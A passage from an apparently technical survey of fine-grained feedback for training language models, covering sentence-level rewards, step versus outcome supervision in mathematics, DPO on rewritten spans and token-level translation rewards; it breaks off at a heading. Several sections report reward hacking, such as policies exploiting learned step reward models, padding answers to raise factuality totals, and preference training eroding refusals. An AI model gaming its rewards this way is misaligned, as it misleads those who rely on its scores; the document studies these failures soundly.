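| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 43.13 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 44.29 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 43.61 | 94 |

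Without the factuality model, the policy became less factual than it had been before reinforcement learning. It learned to answer directly, without drawing on the passages. When asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized in 2012, it answered about $2 billion. In the passages, that sum is the cost of the entire disaster, including compensation and scrapping. Even with dense rewards, an unrewarded property can get worse when another reward encourages behaviour that undermines it.

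Without the relevance model, the policy described the salvage at length and gave the total cost twice. A smaller share of its sentences was factual than with all three models, but its total factuality reward was higher. The average factuality reward per sentence fell from 0.65 to 0.54, but the answers were 76% longer, so if the sentences were of similar length, the total rose by almost half.

### What the preference comparison leaves mixed together

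The preference reward model is the weakest part of the comparison. Its accuracy is 57.2%, only seven points above chance, while the completeness model's is 21 points above chance. A policy trained on a reward this unreliable would probably do poorly wherever in the output the reward was placed.

The two accuracies aren't fully comparable. A program labelled the completeness pairs by a fixed rule, whereas the preference labels contain human workers' inconsistencies, which no model can predict. Wu and colleagues attribute the preference model's low accuracy to the greater ambiguity of judging a long answer as a whole than of looking for one kind of fault. If they are right, marks yield a better reward model for about the same annotation time. But that advantage comes from the information in the marks, and a developer could keep it while giving the reward only at the end of the answer. The preference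 model might also have improved with more data, and OpenAI collected comparisons on more than ten times as many prompts for InstructGPT.

The two policies' rewards differed in information, placement and objective. The policies also differed in the KL coefficient, which was 0.2 for the preference policy and 0.3 for the fine-grained one.

A third policy could separate the effects of these differences if it used the same three reward models and weights but received the sum of all the scores at the last token. Any remaining gap between it and the fine-grained policy would come from where the reward is placed, and any gap between it and the preference policy would come from the information and the objective. Wu and colleagues report no such run for question answering in the paper or its appendices. Their only evidence about placement alone is the toxicity experiment, which uses no human-labelled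 segments.

### Step labels and reinforcement learning in mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test of human segment labels because the whole-response reward is much more accurate. A program can check a final answer almost perfectly, whereas the preference model of Wu and colleagues was barely better than chance. The natural segment is a step of the solution. Researchers call training on step labels "process supervision" and training on final answers "outcome supervision".

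*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Annotators looked for the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a false statement or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

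Uesato and colleagues trained two reward models. The outcome model learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its training data consisted of 96 sampled solutions to each training problem. The step model learned from the human labels to predict whether the solution was correct so far. The human dataset was small, so the step model started from the outcome model's parameters and benefited from both kinds of label.

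Uesato and colleagues used the reward models for both reranking and reinforcement learning. In reranking, the policy wrote 96 solutions to each test problem and a reward model helped choose one, without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, they trained the policy by expert iteration, which repeatedly samples solutions, selects good ones and fine-tunes the policy on them. With the outcome model, they selected the best of 96 complete solutions. With the step model, they sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the best one and continued from there. The step scores guided this search, and the method did not use the advantages or value model of PPO.

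The table gives the percentage of wrong final answers. All rows start from a policy fine-tuned on human-written solutions.

| Further training of the policy | One answer, no reranking | Majority vote among 96 | Reranking with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with the outcome model | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
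| Reinforcement learning with the step model | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

The first column shows the effect of reinforcement learning without reranking. Training with the outcome model led to an improvement of 9.9 points, compared with 6.7 for the step model. With a majority vote, the two policies were nearly equal. Human step labels therefore did not lead to better final answers in reinforcement learning.

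Using the step model instead of the outcome model made little difference in reranking either. For the policy without further training, the error was 14.8% after reranking with the outcome model and 14.1% with the step model, a difference of about nine of the 1,319 test problems.

The main reason may be that the outcome model had learned to find errors on its own. Its predictions after each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In a chatbot's answer, by contrast, a false date often has no effect on the rest of the text.

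Step supervision mattered more for the quality of the reasoning than for the accuracy of final answers. Uesato and colleagues had annotators check solutions with correct final answers and counted how many contained a wrong step. The share was 19.8% for a policy that had learned almost entirely from final answers and 11.4% for one that had imitated human solutions. One such solution gave the right number of face masks for two days but included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". The two policies had similar rates of wrong final answers, at 23.5% and 22.3%.

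Reasoning errors could also be reduced without human labels on model-written steps. The policy that started without human solutions made reasoning errors in 5.5% of cases when the outcome model was used as the reward and for reranking. The best policies with and without these labels had error rates between 3% and 4%, too close to separate because each estimate rests on 200 solutions and the two annotators often disagreed.

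### Reranking with 800,000 step labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI on a much larger scale. They used harder, competition-style problems from the MATH dataset and models fine-tuned from GPT-4. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, roughly 80 times as many labels as DeepMind had. They did no reinforcement learning, and all their results concern choosing the best of many solutions from a fixed model.

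Labellers rated each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. Lightman and colleagues argue that this takes little more work than judging the whole solution, since someone who doesn't rely on the final answer has to look for the first mistake anyway. To get more from each label, they mostly showed labellers solutions that were wrong but that the current step model rated highly.

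The step model scores a solution by the probability that every step is correct, which it calculates by multiplying the probabilities for the individual steps. This favours shorter solutions, whereas a reward of +1 per clean sentence favours longer outputs. If each step has a 98% chance of being correct, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a twenty-step solution 0.67. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias against solutions with more steps. Using the lowest step probability as the score avoids this bias, and changed the result by less than a point.

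The step model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. It beat the outcome model at every number of solutions tested, and its lead grew as that number increased. The ranking was the same on newer exam questions, with 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | Outcome model | Step model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
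| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

These large models had different training data. The outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the step model was trained on solutions chosen to fool it. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test with small models, using the large step model instead of human labellers to grade the same solutions in two ways. Some small models were trained on the location of the first mistake, and others only on whether the solution contained any mistake. A third group was trained on whether the final answer was right.

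Models trained on the location of the mistake did best at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Models trained only on whether a mistake existed came next, ahead of those trained on final-answer labels, which can mark a solution correct when it reaches the right answer by luck. The first two groups were trained on the same solutions, labelled by the same grader, so the difference between their results comes from knowing where the mistake is. This is better evidence for the value of location than anything in the question-answering experiment, though the grader was itself a model and no policy was trained on the resulting feedback.

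Lightman and colleagues attribute the gain to credit assignment. On hard problems most solutions fail, so learning that another has failed provides little information. Suppose 90% of solutions fail and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps. Learning that a solution failed then provides 0.15 bits of information, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Learning which step contains the first mistake adds 3.3 bits.

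They also suggest why DeepMind found so little difference. In their small-model experiments, a small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and a larger number of step labels works better. This fits the reranking results of Uesato and colleagues. It doesn't show what 800,000 labels would have done in reinforcement learning, where a policy gradually learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

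The step model had weaknesses that a policy could exploit. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's, and the task is to find the probability that both bags end up with their original contents. One solution counted five favourable outcomes, one per colour, but missed that Bob has two balls of the right colour to choose from after Alice's move. The step model accepted this faulty count. In reranking, such a mistake affects only one problem, but in reinforcement learning it trains the policy to repeat the error.

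### DeepSeek's case against step reward models

The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave this risk as a reason to avoid step reward models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model for long reasoning. DeepSeek used no neural reward model for steps or outcomes on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model to prevent this would take a lot of computation and complicate the process.

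DeepSeek had tried step rewards early in the project. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it gave up on them partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. These two objections are specific to step rewards, whereas reward hacking is a problem for any learned reward. DeepSeek used neural preference models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

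DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, with a reward from rules that checked the final answer and the format. GRPO then gave every token in a solution the same advantage, though solutions could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later twice that. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because this method gives so little help in assigning credit, it relies on many samples. R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million solutions, with 512 per training step over 10,400 steps. Rewards for individual reasoning steps are evidently unnecessary for problems with checkable answers if a developer can generate that many solutions, though they might have reduced the number needed.

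R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, faults that a final-answer reward ignores. DeepSeek addressed them in the next model, R1, by first training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and by adding a reward for the share of words in the right language. The language reward slightly lowered performance.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) interprets DeepSeek's decision not to use step rewards as dependent on the task. A program can check answers in mathematics and code, so step rewards are unnecessary there, but rewarding only the outcome may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. It also argues that R1-Zero would not have learned to correct its own mistakes if each step had been scored.

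The guide cites no experiment for this last claim, but the labelling rules in the earlier studies lend it some support. Uesato and colleagues count every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, even if the model later corrects the mistake. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, so one clearly wrong step gives the whole solution a low score. A policy trained on either rule would gain little reward by writing "wait" and starting again. This problem is specific to these rules, and a developer could instead reward the step that makes the correction.

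Other papers acknowledge the risk of reward hacking and look for safer ways to use step scores. *VeriGate* (2026) says step reward models improve credit assignment and speed up learning, but warns against using them as the main reward because a policy can exploit their systematic errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against declared rules about its inputs and outputs. This needs no step labels, but it only works where someone can write the rules.

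Step reward models also may not generalise well. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing ones typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that they did worse than general language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step.

Work on step judges has nevertheless continued, often outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies them to systems that look up documents while they reason, where each step must be both logical and supported by what the system found. Its judge writes out its reasons before giving a verdict, and the scores guide a search that produces preference pairs for training. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a judge to assess every step of a biology protocol, name the type of error, and assess the whole protocol separately.

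## Preference training on rewritten spans

Developers can also use marked spans without converting them into numerical rewards. Someone corrects the marked part of an answer, and a preference loss such as DPO then trains the policy to prefer the corrected answer to the original. This needs no learned reward model, so it avoids the reward hacking that discouraged DeepSeek from using step rewards.

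### Two answers that differ in one date

Suppose an editor changes 1788 to 1913 in the Canberra answer and leaves everything else alone. The repaired answer $y_c$ is the chosen one and the original $y_r$ the rejected one. For a single token, write

$$\rho_t(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' sums of these terms. If the answers first differ at token $k$, all earlier terms are equal and drop out:

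$$\sum_t\rho_t(y_c)-\sum_t\rho_t(y_r)=\sum_{t\ge k}\rho_t(y_c)-\sum_{t\ge k}\rho_t(y_r)$$

The eleven words before the year therefore get no direct training signal. Two independently written answers would differ from the start, and DPO would train on every difference in wording, relevant or not.

Both answers go on to say, in the same seven words, that Parliament moved there from Melbourne in 1927, but these words do not cancel in the loss because the policy predicts them after the correct date, 1913, in one answer and after the wrong date, 1788, in the other. DPO makes this true sentence more likely after 1913 and less likely after 1788. The two effects largely offset each other if the model treats both contexts alike, but the loss doesn't guarantee that. When the correction comes early in a long answer, most of the tokens come after it and are affected in this way.

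A stricter method compares only the spans. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) uses ordinary likelihood training on an editor's replacement text at the point of failure. It also describes a DPO version that would train the model away from the original span, but leaves the comparison to future work. For image descriptions, *HII-DPO* (2026) pairs only the sentences that contain a hallucination, because a rejected full answer still includes correct facts.

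### Rewrite chains from 277 answers

CH-Wang and colleagues tested repairs on long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to difficult questions about a supplied document, such as a restaurant review or a research paper. Annotators had marked 1,303 disliked spans in 277 answers. The same model then fixed these spans one at a time, from left to right, using the document, the answer, and all of one annotator's marks and reasons. It printed the whole answer after each repair, so an answer with five disliked spans became a chain of six versions, including the original.

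The repairs were not always small, because the model could edit beyond the marked words to keep the text coherent. In one answer about a review of a nacho restaurant, the model expanded a sentence about generous toppings into an explanation of why badly covered chips make the dish unsatisfying. The researchers used a program to check the edit distance between versions and regenerated chains in which a step contained several edits.

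CH-Wang and colleagues built four kinds of preference pair from this material and trained a policy on each. They trained a fifth policy on a sample of the stepwise pairs, to match the number of pairs in the other groups. Judges then compared the policies' answers, and Elo ratings summarise the wins and losses.

| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
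| Supervised training on the final versions | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons of two answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First repair preferred to the original | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Final version preferred to the original | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each version preferred to the previous one, sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each version preferred to the previous one, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

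Stepwise repairs lead ordinary comparisons by 169 points, which means winning about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for that lead runs from 4 to 247. The human ratings are imprecise because 263 judgements among seven models give only about a dozen per pair. Stepwise repairs lead full rewrites by only 22 points, with an interval from −52 to 155, so that difference is not significant.

The policy trained on ordinary comparisons also skipped the supervised stage that came before all the other preference training. That stage did not improve the ratings by itself, but it may have prepared the policy for the preference training. A bigger difference is that only the repairs use the annotators' marks and reasons.

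CH-Wang and colleagues say that 9% more annotation time raised the rating from 1612 to 1634. Training both policies required the annotators' marks, so the relevant baseline is 1465, the rating of the policy trained on ordinary comparisons.

Comparisons among the rewrite policies give more evidence about localisation. With 277 pairs each, training on single repairs sampled from all along the chains worked about as well as training on full rewrites, which change nearly five spans at once. Human judges rated the single repairs 8 points higher, and the GPT-4 judge rated them 15 points lower. Using all 1,303 pairs added little. Training only on first repairs scored 95 points lower than training on the sample with human judges, and 167 points lower with the GPT-4 judge. First repairs change the earliest disliked span, so they give little training on the later parts of an answer.

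CH-Wang and colleagues infer from the result for the sampled pairs that marking one span per answer could be enough. But when a pair comes from late in a chain, both versions already contain the earlier repairs, which also required marked spans.

Supervised training on the final versions had no effect, while training the policy to prefer them to the originals added 235 points. With so few examples, the policy evidently learned more from the contrast between good and bad text than from the good text alone.

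### Training that makes both answers less likely

CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses for each kind of pair and used validation data to choose among them. DPO was best only for ordinary comparisons, and it could degenerate catastrophically on stepwise repairs. They suggest likelihood displacement as a possible cause. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the log-probability of the preferred answers falling while the training loss also falls.

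DPO can make both versions of an answer less likely because it rewards only a wider gap between their log-probabilities. Suppose both versions start at −40, and training moves the repaired one to −45 and the original to −60. The gap is now 15 and the loss is lower, but both versions are less likely than before, and the lost probability has gone to other texts.

Razin and colleagues produced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

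Their explanation rests on how a model scores the next token. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, and its score is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. DPO moves the hidden state towards the preferred token's list and away from the rejected one's. In a toy example, each word has two numbers, the first for how negative it is, with (1, 1) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by (1, 1) − (2, 1) = (−1, 0). This changes the score of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but only the score of "Yes" rises.

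Something similar can happen when a rewrite corrects a date. The years 1788 and 1913 follow the same eleven words, so the model predicts both from the same hidden state. Training can therefore make both less likely and some third year more likely.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states over all tokens of each answer. With $H_c$ and $H_r$ for the two sums, their similarity score is

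$$H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

In ordinary preference data, preferred answers lost more probability the higher this score was. Edit distance, which is often blamed for such losses, did not predict them. This result doesn't rule out the problem in rewrite chains, since ordinary datasets probably contain few pairs that differ in only one span. After a small repair, the two sums are almost equal, so the score is close to zero, the highest value it can have when both sums have the same magnitude.

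The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers that the model had written itself. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

### How other losses move the two answers

An extra likelihood term for the preferred answers stopped the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, measured by a length-corrected version of the score, worked even better. Such a filter would probably discard most of a rewrite chain, so training on small repairs needs a different loss. One option is DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the starting model. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes DPO-Positive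 as aimed particularly at pairs with a small edit distance.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, instead specify which way each answer should move. Let $r_c$ and $r_r$ be $\beta$ times the sum of $\rho_t$ over the chosen and the rejected answer. Their two losses are

$$L_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_c)+\sigma(r_r),\qquad L_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_c)-\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

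APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down is meant to lower both, with a larger drop for the rejected one. The derivatives show how strongly each loss raises or lowers these probabilities. In the table, a plus sign means training makes the text more likely, and "shared opening" means the words before the first difference.

| Loss and stage of training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Shared opening |
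|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, at the start | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| APO-zero, at the start | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| APO-down, at the start | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| DPO, at $r_c=0$ and $r_r=-2$ | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| APO-zero, at the same point | +0.25 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| APO-down, at the same point | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

The preferred and rejected answers share an opening, so the push on that opening is the sum of the pushes on the two answers. These cancel throughout training only under DPO. APO-down, which CH-Wang and colleagues selected for every kind of rewritten pair, also lowers the probability of the correct text before the repair, so exact localisation can't explain their results. A drop in the preferred answer's probability isn't a fault in itself, since their best policies came from a loss designed to cause it. The pushes in both APO losses weaken as the answers move away from their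 starting probabilities, which may have prevented the collapse.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo revise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts, and measured accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. At its best checkpoint, APO-zero gained 7.65 percentage points, while DPO gained 0.55 and APO-down did worst, losing 1.05. They recommend APO-zero when the preferred answers are better than what the policy writes, and APO-down when they are worse. GPT-4-turbo's revisions fit the first case. Half-repaired answers by the policy's own base model may fit the second, although APO-down also won when the final version was the preferred answer.

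A control in the same study separates the effect of the preferred answer's quality from the effect of its closeness to the rejected answer. When GPT-4-turbo wrote new answers instead of revising the old ones, APO-zero's gain of 7.65 points became a loss of 1.70. Revising therefore helped a great deal, even though the same strong model produced the preferred answers in both cases. But the revisions changed far more than a single span. They differed from the originals by 1,108 characters on average, compared with 1,258 between two independent answers by the Llama model.

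### Extra weight for the repaired words

A developer can also keep DPO and make the repaired tokens count for more. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had people correct false statements in a model's descriptions of images. The 1,400 answers had 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments on average. Each answer's log-probability in the DPO loss became a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\in\text{unchanged}}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\gamma\sum_{t\in\text{corrected}}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

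with $\gamma=5$ and $N$ equal to the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones.

As in the translation experiments, most of the benefit came from better feedback, and weighting the rewritten spans added little. The original model hallucinated in 109 of 146 test answers. Fine-tuning on human-labelled questions about images reduced this to 95, adding the corrections with plain DPO reduced it to 84, and adding the weights reduced it to 81. With the weights, the model made fewer errors about positions but more about numbers. Training on 200 corrections worked about as well as training on ten times as many ordinary comparisons from another project.

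*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) describes a training method that uses no corrections. The loss raises the probability of segments marked as good, lowers that of segments marked as bad, and ignores neutral ones. Yu and colleagues object that this method doesn't teach the policy what to write in place of an error.

The case for localised training is stronger when a few tokens determine whether the whole output is correct. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) train models to extract labelled records from text, using rejected outputs that each contain one realistic error, such as a wrong label or a missing record. They found that part of DPO's update went to brackets and field names. They therefore add ordinary likelihood training on preferred tokens that the policy still gives a low probability.

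In a clinical communication task, supervised training of Llama-3.1-8B gave an F1 of 74.5 for detailed labels. Further training raised this to 75.8 with DPO, 75.6 with DPO-Positive, and 80.6 with the new loss. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered the F1 for broad labels from 73.4 to 68.3, while the new loss raised it to 78.8. The term added in the new loss is more supervised training on difficult tokens, so these gains reflect both a changed objective and better placement of the training signal.

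Other losses from 2026 differ mainly in how they choose the important tokens. *TD-DPO* (2026) constructs pairs that differ in a few key tokens and weights shared and differing tokens separately. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) adds a second preference loss on the span where the answers diverge most. *GAW-PO* (2026) describes a problem with an earlier method that reduces a token's weight if the other answer contains a close match anywhere. For example, if a rejected answer says Canberra was founded in 1927, and the correct answer gives 1927 as the year Parliament moved there, the method would reduce the weight of the wrong date because it appears in both answers.

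### Masking the true sentences of a rejected answer

Sentence labels can improve DPO even if nobody rewrites anything. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, sampled several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had another model label every sentence as true or false. The answer with the largest share of true sentences became the chosen one, and the answer with the smallest share the rejected one. Their loss then counts only the true sentences of the chosen answer and the false sentences of the rejected one:

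$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t\in\text{true},\,y_c}\rho_t(y_c)-\beta\sum_{t\in\text{false},\,y_r}\rho_t(y_r)\Big)$$

If the Canberra answer with the wrong founding date lost a comparison, this loss would push down only its second sentence.

Gu and colleagues compared the two losses directly. The first column of results uses the model that produced the training labels. The second uses FactScore, a separate program that checks individual facts.

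| Training | Sentences judged true | Facts judged true by FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Plain DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Masked DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The mask accounts for about a third of the total gain by either measure. This is fairly clean evidence that location information helps, because the labels had already determined which answer was chosen in both cases. Plain DPO achieved the other two thirds. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* notes that DPO can perform some credit assignment implicitly, so tokens with equal coefficients do not necessarily have equal influence.

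Masked training also made the policy state fewer claims, both false and true. In biographies, which were absent from the training data, the average number of false claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2, and the average number of true ones fell from 16.8 to 12.2.

The source of the preferred answers mattered even more than the mask. When Gu and colleagues gave the model a reference document while it wrote the preferred answers, but not the rejected ones, only 39.4% of the trained policy's sentences were true, a smaller share than before training. The policy wrote nearly twice as many true sentences as the untrained model and almost three times as many false ones. It had apparently learned to give more detail without the knowledge to support it. A repair that supplies a missing fact carries the same risk, because a policy trained to prefer "1913" to "1788" may learn to state dates without learning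 the correct one. The risk was lower for CH-Wang and colleagues' policies because their prompts always included the source document.

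## Rewards from errors that a model marks

Rewriting methods and masked DPO train on a fixed set of answers, so each answer needs marks only once. Reinforcement learning needs marks on every new answer, far more than people can supply. At one minute per text, marking the 200,000 texts from one of Wu and colleagues' toxicity runs would take more than 3,300 hours. For question answering, Wu and colleagues used classifiers trained on human marks of the same kind of answer. In most later systems, the marks come from a model less closely tied to human judgement, and in some of these systems nobody marked any text.

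### Severity maps in translation

Error-based rewards for translation have the closest connection to human feedback. The metric xCOMET predicts which stretches of a translation are wrong and whether each error is minor, major or critical. It learned this from human assessments, including MQM error marks, so professional judgement still shapes its predictions, although no professional sees the policy's translations. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) used these predictions to train NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, and two larger language models, Tower and Gemma 2.

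A severity map turns the predictions into rewards by giving every word in an error span the number for that error's severity and every other word the number for correct text. The metric and the policy may split words into different tokens, so Ramos and colleagues match them by whole words and give each piece of a word the same reward. This matching aligns the boundaries, but a word's total reward still grows with its number of pieces.

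They tried five maps on English–French translation with NLLB. COMET22 is another learned metric from the same family as xCOMET.

| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | – | – | – | – | 86.01 | 45.63 |
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 | 45.44 |
| MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 | 45.68 |
| MQM weights, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 | 41.47 |
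| Chosen map | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 | 46.58 |
| Chosen map, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 | 45.89 |

Only the chosen map beat supervised training on COMET22. Ramos and colleagues credit its gradual steps, but the reversed version has equally gradual steps and brought no such gain. Unlike the reversed version, the chosen map puts most of its reward range between a correct word and a minor error, and it gives every word a positive reward, even a critical error. Under this map, a clean ten-word translation scores 80 points, and adding two critically wrong words raises the score to 82.

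Padding apparently didn't become a serious problem, since extra words would have lowered BLEU, and BLEU rose. Rewarding each word may even have helped. A missing word can't be marked as an error, so under the MQM weights a policy can avoid a penalty by leaving out a difficult word. Under the chosen map, it forgoes up to eight points by doing so. Ramos and colleagues did not test this explanation.

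### Rewards for words or for sentences

The main comparison used the chosen map. For the sentence-level policy, the training program averaged the predicted errors into one score per translation. Both policies started from the same supervised model.

| Direction | COMET22, supervised | COMET22, sentence reward | COMET22, word rewards | xCOMET, sentence reward | xCOMET, word rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
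| English–German | 87.18 | 87.10 | 88.27 | 95.50 | 96.18 |
| German–English | 87.22 | 87.21 | 87.91 | 95.17 | 96.02 |
| English–French | 86.01 | 86.08 | 87.17 | 91.68 | 92.17 |
| French–English | 88.22 | 88.31 | 88.46 | 95.53 | 95.27 |

Word rewards did better on COMET22 in every translation direction. Ramos and colleagues claim the same for all the learned metrics, but word rewards did worse in French–English on xCOMET, the metric that supplied the rewards.

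Two other results in the same study suggest that assigning rewards to individual words did little by itself. Ramos and colleagues also trained policies on BLEU, once as a single score and once spread over the words by reward shaping, which adds no information. The two versions differed by less than 0.2 points on COMET22 in all four directions. With the MQM weights, word rewards scored 85.97 in English–French, slightly below the sentence reward's 86.08. If the sentence reward also used MQM weights, as its name (xCOMET-MQM) suggests, this is the fairer comparison, and the advantage of word rewards came from changing the error weights, and therefore the objective.

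The gain from word rewards also depended on the training algorithm. Ramos and colleagues tried a version of REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, that multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own reward. This is the direct weighting described earlier, so the reward for an error does not affect the earlier words that led to it. If the map assigns only positive rewards, this method raises the probability of even critical errors, though less than that of correct words. Over many samples the common offset cancels, and only the differences between the rewards matter. Moving from sentence to word rewards gained 0.17 points of COMET22 with REINFORCE and 1.09 with PPO. PPO passes later rewards back to earlier words, which improves credit assignment but also favors longer translations, so the larger gain has two possible causes.

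The English–French results for chrF, which measures character overlap, look wrong. The score fell from about 67.6 to 60 whenever the policy trained on word rewards from xCOMET. It fell by about the same amount under all five maps, including the MQM weights, which left BLEU unchanged. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training favoured token-level features over characters. A difference in how they computed the score seems at least as likely, since the drop did not occur in English–German.

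### What professional translators saw

Because xCOMET was used both to train and to score the policies, the human evaluation is stronger evidence than the metrics. Two professional translators scored 200 English–German translations from 0 to 100. One gave the policy trained with word rewards 66.9 and the policy trained with a sentence reward 66.8; the other gave them 56.1 and 57.6. On the full test set, COMETKiwi, a metric that needs no reference, scored the word-reward policy 2.3 points higher than the same sentence-reward policy. The sample may be too small to show a modest improvement, or the policy may have learned to score higher on a family of related metrics without translating better.

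A second human evaluation, with Tower and a newer test set, favoured word-level rewards over sentence-level rewards, 82.6 to 80.3. Ramos and colleagues had sampled equal numbers of short and long texts, and the advantage was larger for the long ones. This fits the earlier argument that a single score is less informative for a longer text. In both evaluations, the sentence-level policy was trained on xCOMET's own overall score, so the two policies differed in the information their rewards contained as well as in where those rewards were placed.

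Google has since used the idea to train its released TranslateGemma models. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the error spans came from AutoMQM, a language model fine-tuned to mark translation errors, and from a second model that judges naturalness. Google converted AutoMQM's marks with the default MQM weights, added the resulting token-level advantages to advantages from whole-translation scores, and normalised the sums over the batch. The developers cite better credit assignment and training efficiency as their reasons. The whole-translation scores also cover a gap in the marks, since they can fall when a word is missing.

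### Critiques from GPT-4o

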